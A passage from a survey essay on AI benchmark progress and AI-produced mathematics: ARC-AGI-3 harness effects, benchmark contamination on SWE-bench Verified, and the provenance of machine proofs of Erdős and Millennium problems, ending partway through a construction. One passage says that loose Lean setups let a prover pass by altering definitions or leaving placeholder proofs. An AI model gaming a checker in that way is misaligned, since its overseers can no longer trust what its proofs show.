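*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that Astra keeps notes in its own shorthand. In the game s5i5, for example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", a plan to lengthen one coloured part and shorten another. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing many more moves than people even after they could win the games.

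The plain version of the second prediction is therefore wrong. Models went from almost no success to beating a typical human player on games whose rules nobody had published. But the number of moves measures only the experience gained inside the game. Chollet's definition also includes earlier practice, and a model trained on trillions of tokens starts with far more experience than any person. Astra also understood the new games mostly with tools it already had, since its equations and code-like notes draw on mathematics and programming that people wrote down.

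### Why Astra has two scores

The Standard harness keeps only the model's past moves and the notes in its visible replies, and discards the rest of its reasoning after every move. The Provider Adapter preserves that hidden reasoning and uses compaction, which summarises a long history instead of discarding the oldest parts.

OpenAI had pointed out the problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol working out the same game afresh on every move. When the engineers let the model keep its reasoning and turned on compaction, its score on the easier public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. They estimated that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on those games.

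Memory seems to matter more than the amount of reasoning before each move. Astra scored 96.7 per cent using the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none", compared with 62.7 per cent using the Standard harness with reasoning at its maximum. Under the Standard harness, Astra also scored higher with reasoning set to "none" (35.2 per cent) than to "low" (17.5 per cent). This may be because a model with no hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

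The right score to use depends on the comparison. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, so it gives a like-for-like comparison between Sol, at 7.8 per cent, and Astra, at 62.7 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8 with Astra's 99.9, which came from a different test. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, since the human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

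### Practice, scaffolding and computing power

Critics have offered three other explanations for the rise, and they have different consequences for the pace claim.

One explanation is that developers trained their models on similar puzzles. The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. During a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The puzzles use these colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers could go much further by having a model invent new puzzles and try to solve them, checking the answers with a program, and training the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a private puzzle may closely resemble one the model has already practised.

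Keeping a benchmark's games private makes it harder to train a model for them but doesn't rule it out. Claude Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 described the hidden rules before making its first move. It did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

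Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of the same type. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one weak result could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite trailing far behind overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made broader gains, though much smaller ones than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggested. The rise most likely came partly from practice on similar games and partly from a more general improvement, but nobody outside the companies can say how much each contributed.

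Practice of this kind would do more to change the pace claim than to support it. If a model invented the practice puzzles and a program checked the answers, the gains didn't come from recorded human knowledge. If companies paid people to play similar games and write down their reasoning, the gains came from human records, but ones made for training. Companies can keep producing such records, so this version of the claim no longer implies that progress will slow when the inherited stock runs out.

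If the private games had leaked, the pace claim would still hold for this benchmark, because the scores would reflect stored answers. The foundation acknowledges a small risk of this, since it has to send the 55 games used in the table's tests through the companies' servers. It guards another 55 more tightly, and a similar score on those would be better evidence that the systems weren't relying on stored answers.

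The second explanation is scaffolding, software that people build around a model to help it with a task. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent unaided and 97.1 per cent with scaffolding that researchers at Duke University had developed while working on a few public games. In another game, it scored 0 per cent with or without the scaffolding. The researchers' strategies supplied much of the ability the model lacked in the first game, but they didn't carry over to the second. If the recent gains had come from strategies like these, they would be due to human knowledge added through the scaffolding instead of the training data.

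This doesn't explain Astra's scores. The Standard harness contains no strategies, and the Provider Adapter adds memory but no information about the games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet likewise rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, claim to have raised Opus 5's score from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent with their own harness. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how much their software contributes to the play.

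The third explanation is money spent on computation. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The score counts moves but not the computation between them, so a model can examine many possible moves before it makes one. These results may well require heavy computation. But computation isn't a record of what people know, so if it drives progress, the limits on progress will be chips, electricity and money, at least until models become more efficient. There have already been some gains in efficiency. Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol scores above 90 per cent on both older versions of ARC-AGI at a negligible cost per puzzle.

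### When the answers are in the training data

Models had learned some of the answers to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, as we would expect if the pace claim were true. The test contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before anyone fixed it, and succeeds if its changes pass tests it can't see. The projects are public and popular, so a model may have trained on the human programmers' fixes.

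OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a February 2026 audit in which OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem when GPT-5 gave it little more than an identification number. GPT-5 had access to the answers, which could have biased the result, so a second model checked that it hadn't revealed too much.

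GPT-5.2 provided further evidence by solving 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't clearly call for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django, the web framework involved, had added a setting of that name around version 4.1. A programmer who had never seen the fix would have had little reason to add the setting.

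The audit also found errors that lower scores. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and judged that 59.4 per cent of them had serious flaws, such as tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set. A model that had never seen the fixes would struggle to score much above 84 per cent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 per cent. Further gains near that level would be as likely to come from remembering the fixes as from better programming.

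OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training, and stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI did not estimate how many points came from memory, so the audit doesn't show that earlier gains in programming were illusory. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder signs of contamination there. In a later audit, it estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

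Secret questions can show how much a ranking depends on public ones, though other explanations can rarely be ruled out. Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, from October 2026, reports that the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, had just added a large share of secret tasks. The scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of per cent overnight. Contamination could account for some of the drop, but the new tasks were also deliberately ambiguous, which may have favoured the expensive American models for reasons unrelated to contamination.

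### How much human text is left

The third prediction depends on when text runs out. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated the total stock of public human text and projected how fast developers' training sets would grow. If past trends continued, training sets would be about as large as the total stock between 2026 and 2032. This could happen slightly earlier if developers "overtrain", or use more text than is most efficient for a model of a given size. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) cites a narrower estimate of 2028, or possibly 2026 with overtraining.

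The rapid gains of 2026 therefore came at or near the start of that period. This is evidence, though not decisive, against the idea that progress depends mainly on new text. A slowdown might still come later in the period, and Villalobos and colleagues counted only public text, not private documents and messages.

Developers also seem to have moved towards training that doesn't imitate people, though the best evidence for the size of the shift is Sutskever's second-hand remark about reinforcement learning. Villalobos and colleagues thought progress could continue through model-generated text, learning from fields with plentiful data, and more efficient use of existing data.

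*Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* points out that generated text is less varied than human writing, and that nobody can reliably check its quality on open-ended subjects. Programs can check a grid puzzle, a piece of code or a formal proof, so developers can discard the bad examples and train on the rest. They can't do that with history or legal argument, so if a shortage of human text does slow progress, the slowdown should appear first in such subjects.

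## Sweeps through open mathematics problems: how much was already in print

Because software can check formal proofs, developers can run a model on hundreds of mathematics problems considered unsolved and keep only the proofs that pass the check. But someone may have published the same proof decades ago, and the developers may not know about it.

### Ten problems that already had answers

Paul Erdős wrote more than 1,500 mathematics papers and left many problems scattered across disorganised sources. According to Quanta Magazine, Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, had trouble keeping track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten, so in 2023 he started a website to list them. By the end of October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked as open.

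That month Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the claim was quickly shown to be wrong. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Weil's post has since disappeared, and the researchers involved admitted the mistake.

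The work behind the announcement was a literature search from the start. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was trying out ChatGPT as a way to check the literature when it pointed him to a reference for one of the problems. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently gone to work for OpenAI, then used it to look for more. Their chapter in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) accurately describes the ten "solutions" as already published and lists ten more problems with partial progress in existing papers.

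The search was still useful. Sawhney and Sellke write that mathematicians had wasted a good deal of effort on problems that someone had already solved. A keyword search often misses the earlier solution because the old paper may use different terminology and never mention Erdős. A language model can match differently worded statements that mean the same thing. Google's Gemini later found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled another Erdős problem, though the paper's author hadn't realised it.

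### A public tally

Since then, the mathematician Terence Tao and others have kept a public tally of what AI systems have contributed to Erdős problems. When AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column, Scientific American reported that most of the help had been literature search. The July 2026 survey *From Solvers to Research* gives later figures for four of the tally's categories. It gives two slightly different counts for each category, but the shares below are almost the same with either count.

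| Category | Entries | Share of these four |
|---|---|---|
| AI solution, comparable literature found afterwards | 24 or 25 | 9% |
| AI solution building on literature already known | 37 or 38 | 14–15% |
| Significant collaboration between people and AI | 116 or 132 | 46–47% |
| Literature search | 77 or 84 | 30% |

By July, collaboration had overtaken literature search. The first row contains the results that looked new until somebody found similar work in print. The first two rows cover all the cases where people contributed little and comparable literature existed. In about 40 per cent of those cases, nobody had known about the literature beforehand.

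Another category is for standalone AI solutions, for which nobody has found comparable work. An entry no longer belongs there if someone finds an older paper with a comparable result, so the number of entries at any date is an upper limit on how many are new.

The results in the first row were already in print, but the tally doesn't show whether the system reproduced a proof it had read or found the argument itself. A model that hasn't read the old proof may still find the same short argument because it is the natural one.

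The clearest figures come from a study that ran Gemini over 700 problems marked "open" on Bloom's site and had human experts assess the results. The survey *From Solvers to Research* reports that the study addressed 13 of the problems. Eight of these (62 per cent) already had a solution in the literature, and the solutions to the other five (0.7 per cent of the 700) appeared to be new. The survey warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the figure combines solving problems with searching the literature, and nobody had established that all 700 were really open.

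Counts of AI discoveries drawn from the literature depend on what people claim to have solved. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collected claims about open problems from mathematics preprints, and many of the claims overlapped with the Erdős list. It presents them as evidence of what people are claiming, not as a definitive count of problems solved.

### What a Lean proof establishes

Several later sweeps accepted only proofs written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Mathematicians use it to write definitions, theorems and proofs that a small program called the kernel can check. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem, as stated in Lean, follows from the axioms. Readers can be confident of that without trusting the model or following the argument.

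A careless setup would still allow cheating, such as changing a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivial or filling a gap with Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The strictest checkers compare the statement and every definition it depends on with a trusted copy, allow only Lean's three standard axioms, and recheck the whole proof with the kernel.

No checker can verify that a Lean statement matches what the mathematician meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that n − 1 is less than n for every whole number n from zero up. Lean's subtraction for these numbers never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0, which is not less than 0. Lean would therefore accept a correct disproof of the statement as typed, even though the intended claim is obviously true.

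Erdős problem 741 can be read in three ways. It concerns the density of a set of numbers, which is the share of the first N whole numbers that belong to the set as N grows. For some sets this share never settles and keeps swinging between, say, a third and two-thirds, so "density" could mean the upper limit, the lower limit or an exact value that has to exist. Google DeepMind's system disproved part of the problem on the exact reading and proved it on the upper reading. The lower reading remains open. Both results are correct, but someone still had to decide which question Erdős was asking.

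Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is new or important. It would accept a proof of a textbook result, or of one that nobody would want to use.

### Nine statements and 68 conjectures

DeepMind's sweep, published in May 2026, covered all 353 Erdős problem statements that volunteers and staff had translated into Lean for an open collection. It resolved nine, or 2.5 per cent. Two of the problems had been open for 56 years, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026).

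"Nine Erdős problems" slightly overstates the result. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements belong to seven problems, because the collection splits some problems into parts and includes variants. They count four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. Whether Problem 741 is resolved depends on the meaning of density. For the other two, the system settled two of three parts in one case and only a variant in the other, so the original problems remain open.

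Bloom had previously criticised the use of his list as a benchmark because many of the problems that AI systems solved were obscure, and their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. The unit-distance problem was one of the exceptions. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, he therefore chose the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 problems then open on his site. He included a conjecture only if a person's solution to it would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean.

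The benchmark also addresses a complaint Tao made in a 2026 lecture, that companies announce successes but not failures. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at every conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours for each. The models worked without human help or internet access, but they could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra's two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, but the whole run, including failed attempts, cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per problem resolved.

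Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. One of the three additional results disproved the conjecture in problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that for a set of n numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction got this fraction down to about 0.22. Astra showed that it can be as small as you like if the set is large enough.

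These results are much harder to explain as retrieval than the ones from October 2025. Bloom could still have missed a paper, but specialists have given most of these problems a lot of attention in recent decades, so a forgotten solution is far less likely than for an obscure problem. The repeated runs are also some evidence against retrieval, since a model reciting a stored proof would be more likely to produce the same one each time. Astra disproved problem 74 six times and proved problem 126 four times, and after a first look Adamczewski and Bloom believe each set contains three distinct arguments.

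That doesn't settle how original the ideas are. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had overlooked, and that experts need time to distinguish such a change from a significant new idea. They also say that the benchmark measures how well systems solve problems, not how well they find them, and that finding problems is the harder part in much of mathematics.

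### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Tao predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that AI systems would soon sweep through thousands of conjectures, with results that would "initially seem quite impressive". OpenAI released the results of such a sweep on 6 October 2026. The 722 manuscripts, written by an unnamed and unreleased model, cover 372 "families" of related results.

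International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. That average excludes the problems the model failed to solve. In Epoch's test, excluding failures would have made a success look more than 40 times cheaper than it was.

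| Sweep | Tried | Successes | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini with human experts | 700 problems | 13 (8 already in print) | Experts accepted the answer, old or new |
| Google DeepMind | 353 statements | 9 | A proof in Lean |
| Epoch AI (Astra) | 68 conjectures | 2 | A proof or disproof in Lean for $300 or less |
| OpenAI | About 4,000 problems | 372 families | OpenAI judged the results worth publishing |

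Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9 per cent, but this figure can't be compared with those in the other rows. Some families contain progress on a problem rather than a solution, OpenAI chose both the problems and the results, and it's unclear how many problems a family covers.

OpenAI released Lean versions of many of the proofs and acknowledged that the others might contain errors. Its advisory group of mathematicians said that the batch included solutions to hundreds of open questions, but did not endorse the findings. The group had also recommended publishing the prompts and the computing cost, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computing cost for individual problems. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, responded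 that people should treat that claim as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results.

Lean can make up for some of this secrecy, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who prompted the model, but it can't show how much of the idea was in the prompt. Business Standard also reports that OpenAI plans to improve the citations in future releases. Good citations are important for judging originality because they show which steps the model took from earlier papers.

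### The Navier–Stokes claim

A month earlier, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI made its most famous claim, that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long been looking for situations in which they break down.

According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct but found it very hard to learn from. James Maynard of Oxford said extracting any human understanding from it had been very difficult. He and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement criticising the companies' "misaligned goals".

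People were already close to an answer. Tristan Buckmaster, at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, at Anthropic, were working towards one with the help of AI tools, including OpenAI's chatbot. According to NPR, OpenAI has said that it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and that these rumours helped to inspire its attempt on all the open ones. Even without any mathematics in it, a rumour can help people decide where to use their computing power, so the proof could owe something to other people's progress even if the model produced all of it.

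On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen, at Cambridge, reported a mismatch between OpenAI's paper and its Lean proof. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean check supports the claim that the problem is solved but doesn't verify the paper, which mathematicians were still working through two months after the announcement.

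Outside review is even harder when only a small group can see the proof. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. Proving this is part of another Millennium problem. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before they release it.

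### A result that outsiders noticed

On 24 November OpenAI published a paper claiming that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. The exponent describes how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, and by 2024 mathematicians had lowered the best known upper limit to about 2.371. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that OpenAI had claimed in October that methods could get arbitrarily close to 2.25. The new paper claimed that none could do better. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that the true value is 2, so at least one of these two claims is wrong.

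Outside researchers then noticed that the paper also implies that matrix multiplication cannot have an exponent below 9/4, which may be more important than the result in its title. New Scientist reported their view on 4 December, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). The proof uses element distinctness, the task of checking whether all the items in a list are different. If the exponent were below 9/4, this check would need fewer logic gates than the paper proves it must have.

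That minimum number of gates is the surprising part. For tasks of this kind, researchers had only ever proved that the number of gates must grow in proportion to the length of the list. The paper's minimum grows faster:

gates ≥ n (log n)^a

Here n is the length of the list and a is a positive constant. If a were 1, going from a thousand items to a million would multiply the minimum by 2,000 instead of 1,000. The difference is modest, but researchers had been trying to prove a result of this kind since the early 1970s. Such minimums matter for P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Proving a vastly larger minimum for one of those problems would show that the answer is no. Tel Aviv University's Or Zamir said his estimate of the chance of a resolution might have gone from 1 per cent to 5.

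Ryan Williams, of MIT, called the method a completely new framework for thinking about the limits of computation. If he is right, it would be stronger evidence of originality than anything in the Erdős sweeps, because both the method and the answer would be new. It may still not meet Wolf's standard, since the question was old.

The result still needs outside review. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a Russian news report, says the Lean proof covers a narrower version of the matrix theorem, for circuits that never divide. Zamir told New Scientist he was sure that the step from this version to the gate result was correct. But Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Lean has not fully checked the gate result, and that a separate preprint about it, posted on 4 December, has not been peer reviewed.

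OpenAI had not presented the gate result as a discovery, and Zamir didn't know whether anyone there had read the paper closely before publishing it. The model included element distinctness in the summary without marking it as the more important finding. Shalyt and colleagues argued that judging what matters is a bigger obstacle for AI systems than producing new ideas, and this episode fits their view. The episode also counts against the claim that the ideas must come from people, since nobody had prompted the model for this one.

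### How to check where a result came from

A provenance check on a mathematical result could go as follows:

1. Write down exactly what is supposed to be new, whether that is the answer, the method or both.
2. Search for the answer in every form it might take, including equivalent statements, other fields' terminology and stronger theorems that imply it.
3. Take the main steps of the proof and search for papers that use them on related problems.
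4. Read the prompt and any record of the session to find out what people supplied.
5. Compare the dates of any matching papers with the model's knowledge cutoff, and search the training data if they are open.
6. Publish the result with its proof, ask specialists whether they recognise it, and wait.

GPT-5 had already done the second step when OpenAI's staff announced the model's findings as solutions in October 2025. Outsiders can't do the fourth step for the 722 manuscripts because OpenAI withheld the prompts.

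A literature search can show that a result is old by finding one matching paper, but a failed search only makes it more likely that the result is new, especially if many specialists have worked on the problem. Searches most often miss an earlier result because it appeared in an obscure paper. Even *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems that its compilers had reviewed, dropped a problem in group theory because the answer was already in the literature. An existing answer is more likely to go unnoticed when nobody has reviewed the problems. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a system that automatically extracts open questions from research papers and made 3,800 attempts on problems in four experiments. A question that was open when its paper came out may have been answered since.

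Specialists may all know a result that none of them thinks worth writing up. Mathematicians call such results folklore. Only the sixth step is likely to uncover them, and only if the right specialist reads the claim. Mathematicians also have finished proofs that they haven't published. A project called First Proof tests AI systems on questions that its contributors have solved but never posted answers to. In its second round, seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one of four systems. Anyone outside the project would have thought those questions were open, even after searching the literature.

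The last gap is the training data, which the companies behind the largest models don't let outsiders search. A knowledge cutoff helps only if the earlier work has a date, and an unpublished note or a forum comment may be in the data without anyone knowing it contains the key idea. Later models may also train on a proof once it is published, so Adamczewski and Bloom suggest removing a conjecture from the comparison for any model whose cutoff comes after the conjecture was solved.

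## Two machine proofs examined: primitive sets and unit distances

Mathematicians have worked out which ideas in two machine proofs from the spring of 2026 were already in print. One proof settles a question about sets of whole numbers, and the other disproves a famous conjecture about points in the plane. Specialists rewrote both proofs and traced their parts through the literature.

### Primitive sets

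A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of its members divides another. The set {6, 10, 15} is primitive, but {3, 10, 15} is not, because 3 divides 15. Erdős gave every primitive set a score:

f(A) = Σ 1/(a log a)

The sum runs over the members a of the set A, and log is the natural logarithm. For the set {6, 10, 15}, the sum is 0.093 + 0.043 + 0.025, or about 0.16. For the set of all primes, it is about 1.637. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford University, proved in his doctoral thesis that no primitive set has a larger sum.

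In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of a primitive set is larger than some number x, the highest possible score falls towards 1 as x grows. Lichtman had shown only that it ends up no higher than about 1.399.

On 13 April 2026 Liam Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, a model available to any paying subscriber. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* (2026) reports that Price was 23, had no advanced training in mathematics and didn't know the problem's history. He was trying Erdős problems on the model, as he sometimes did.

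A commenter posted a copy of his prompt in *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, an online discussion started by the user pr337h4m. The prompt told the model not to search the internet, described the task as a test of "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs", and asked for a full proof or disproof. It contained no mathematical hints beyond the problem itself. The model answered after 80 minutes, and Math Inc. later checked a version of the proof in Lean.

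Price therefore chose the problem and offered some encouragement. Erdős and his colleagues had already posed the question and given the correct value, 1.

### A random chain of divisors

The proof uses divisibility chains, which are lists in which each number divides the next, such as 1, 2, 4, 12. A primitive set can contain at most one number from any such chain. Suppose we build a chain at random and write h(n) for the probability that it includes n. Adding up these probabilities over a primitive set A gives

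Σ h(a) = probability that the chain meets A ≤ 1

The conjecture follows if h(n) is at least roughly 1/(n log n) for every large n, so the task is to find a random chain that reaches every large number often enough.

*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument in this form. Its eight writers include Price, Lichtman and Terence Tao. In a post of the same title on his blog, What's new (2026), Tao shows that whenever a limit of this kind is true, some random choice of chains proves it, so searching for such a chain doesn't exclude any true limit.

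Much of the earlier work had relied on one chain, although nobody had described it that way. The chain repeatedly divides a number by its largest prime factor, so it always goes from 12 to 4, then to 2 and 1. A random version that climbs upwards from 1 reaches some numbers with only about 56 per cent of the probability the argument needs, which gives an upper limit of 1/0.56, or about 1.78. Lichtman lowered the limit to 1.399 by also taking the second-largest prime factor into account. He had thought of continuing to the third and beyond, but this led to a complicated optimisation problem.

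GPT-5.4 Pro instead used the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool for studying primes. The function Λ(q) equals log p if q is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. Adding it up over all the divisors of n gives log n. For 12, the divisors that count are 2, 4 and 3, and log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. Dividing each term by log n therefore gives probabilities that add up to 1, and these determine how the new chain moves:

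probability of going from n to n/q = Λ(q)/log n

From 12, the chain has a 44 per cent chance of going to 4 and a 28 per cent chance each of going to 6 or 3. It gives more weight to removing a large prime but doesn't always remove one. The upward version of this chain reaches each large n with a probability very close to 1/(n log n), so the limit falls to 1.

Tao told Scientific American that the people who had worked on the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Mathematicians took some time to agree on what the wrong turn was. In the discussion under Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, one commenter suggested that people had moved too early from whole numbers to continuous quantities. Another objected that Erdős's original argument doesn't do this. The first commenter then explained it better, saying that earlier work mostly tracked a number's size and its largest prime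 factor, while the new proofs use all its prime factors.

### Was it a lucky guess?

People had run these models on Erdős problems thousands of times and mostly reported the successes. One commenter in the discussion therefore wondered whether the proof came from trying many things until one worked. The published summary of the model's reasoning does little to settle this. It shows the model taking up the idea of a random chain, dropping it, looking for counterexamples and then returning to the idea, but the von Mangoldt function never appears.

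The consultancy Arb Research ran GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem ten more times, asking it not to search the internet, and eight runs produced a claimed proof. Almost all the runs used a random chain. None highlighted the von Mangoldt process, though several reached a sharper version of the result by another method. The count comes from a quick reading rather than a full check, but Alexeev and colleagues also refer to several of these outputs as proofs.

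So the model could find the main idea reliably, and chance seems to have affected only the details. The reruns also make it less likely that the model copied a single stored proof. Mathematicians have long used a similar random chain in combinatorics to prove limits on the size of families of sets in which none contains another. The model often named this method in its runs, but nobody had explicitly used it for the scores of primitive sets.

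People then did a lot of work to rewrite the proof. Lichtman called the raw output "actually quite poor" and said an expert had to sift through it to understand the argument. The language of upward and downward chains came largely from this rewriting, which also made the method easier to apply to other problems. Alexeev and colleagues used the method to prove a corrected form of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which specialists had seen as a unifying theorem for the subject. They also used it to give a shorter proof of Lichtman's thesis result.

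The division of labour between people and AI varied from proof to proof. Another autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof of a different 1966 conjecture about infinite divisibility chains. For the shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem, people contributed the downward chain and two key inequalities. The group wrote and reviewed all the final proofs themselves.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* (2026) quotes Tao as saying that the link to random processes could be "a meaningful contribution to the anatomy of integers" that goes beyond solving this one problem. He told Scientific American that its long-term significance was not yet clear.

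### Points one unit apart

The other proof answers a question that Erdős asked in 1946. If you place n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart?

In a 3×3 grid with unit spacing, each of the three rows and three columns contains two pairs of points one unit apart, which makes 12 pairs. A large grid has almost two pairs per point. Choosing a different length as the unit can give more. On an 8×8 chessboard, 112 pairs of squares share an edge, but 168 pairs are a knight's move apart. If we shrink the board until a knight's move is one unit long, the centres of the squares form 168 unit pairs.

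A knight's move has length √5, because 1² + 2² = 5. Erdős chose lengths whose squares are sums of two squares in many different ways, so that each point has neighbours in many directions. The number of unit pairs in his grids grows like

n^(1 + c/log log n)

where c is a positive constant. The exponent is always above 1, but the excess shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that nothing does essentially better. In other words, for any fixed ε above zero, the number of unit pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The best upper limit anyone had proved was of order n^(4/3).

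In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs at distance 1.

Their version gives an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so n^ε doesn't reach 2 until n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Will Sawin, who co-wrote the *Remarks*, soon improved the bound in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). According to ScienceAlert, even his arrangement beats the square grid only from about 10^2,000,000 points upwards. The disproof is therefore about how the count grows for very large n, and doesn't provide a better pattern that anyone could draw.

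### How algebraic number theory supplies the points

The construction treats each point as a complex number, a + bi. Two points are one unit apart if their difference has length 1, so the aim is to find a set of numbers with many such differences.

1. Prime numbers can supply numbers of length 1. Among the complex numbers with whole-number parts, 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1 because 3² + 4² = 5².
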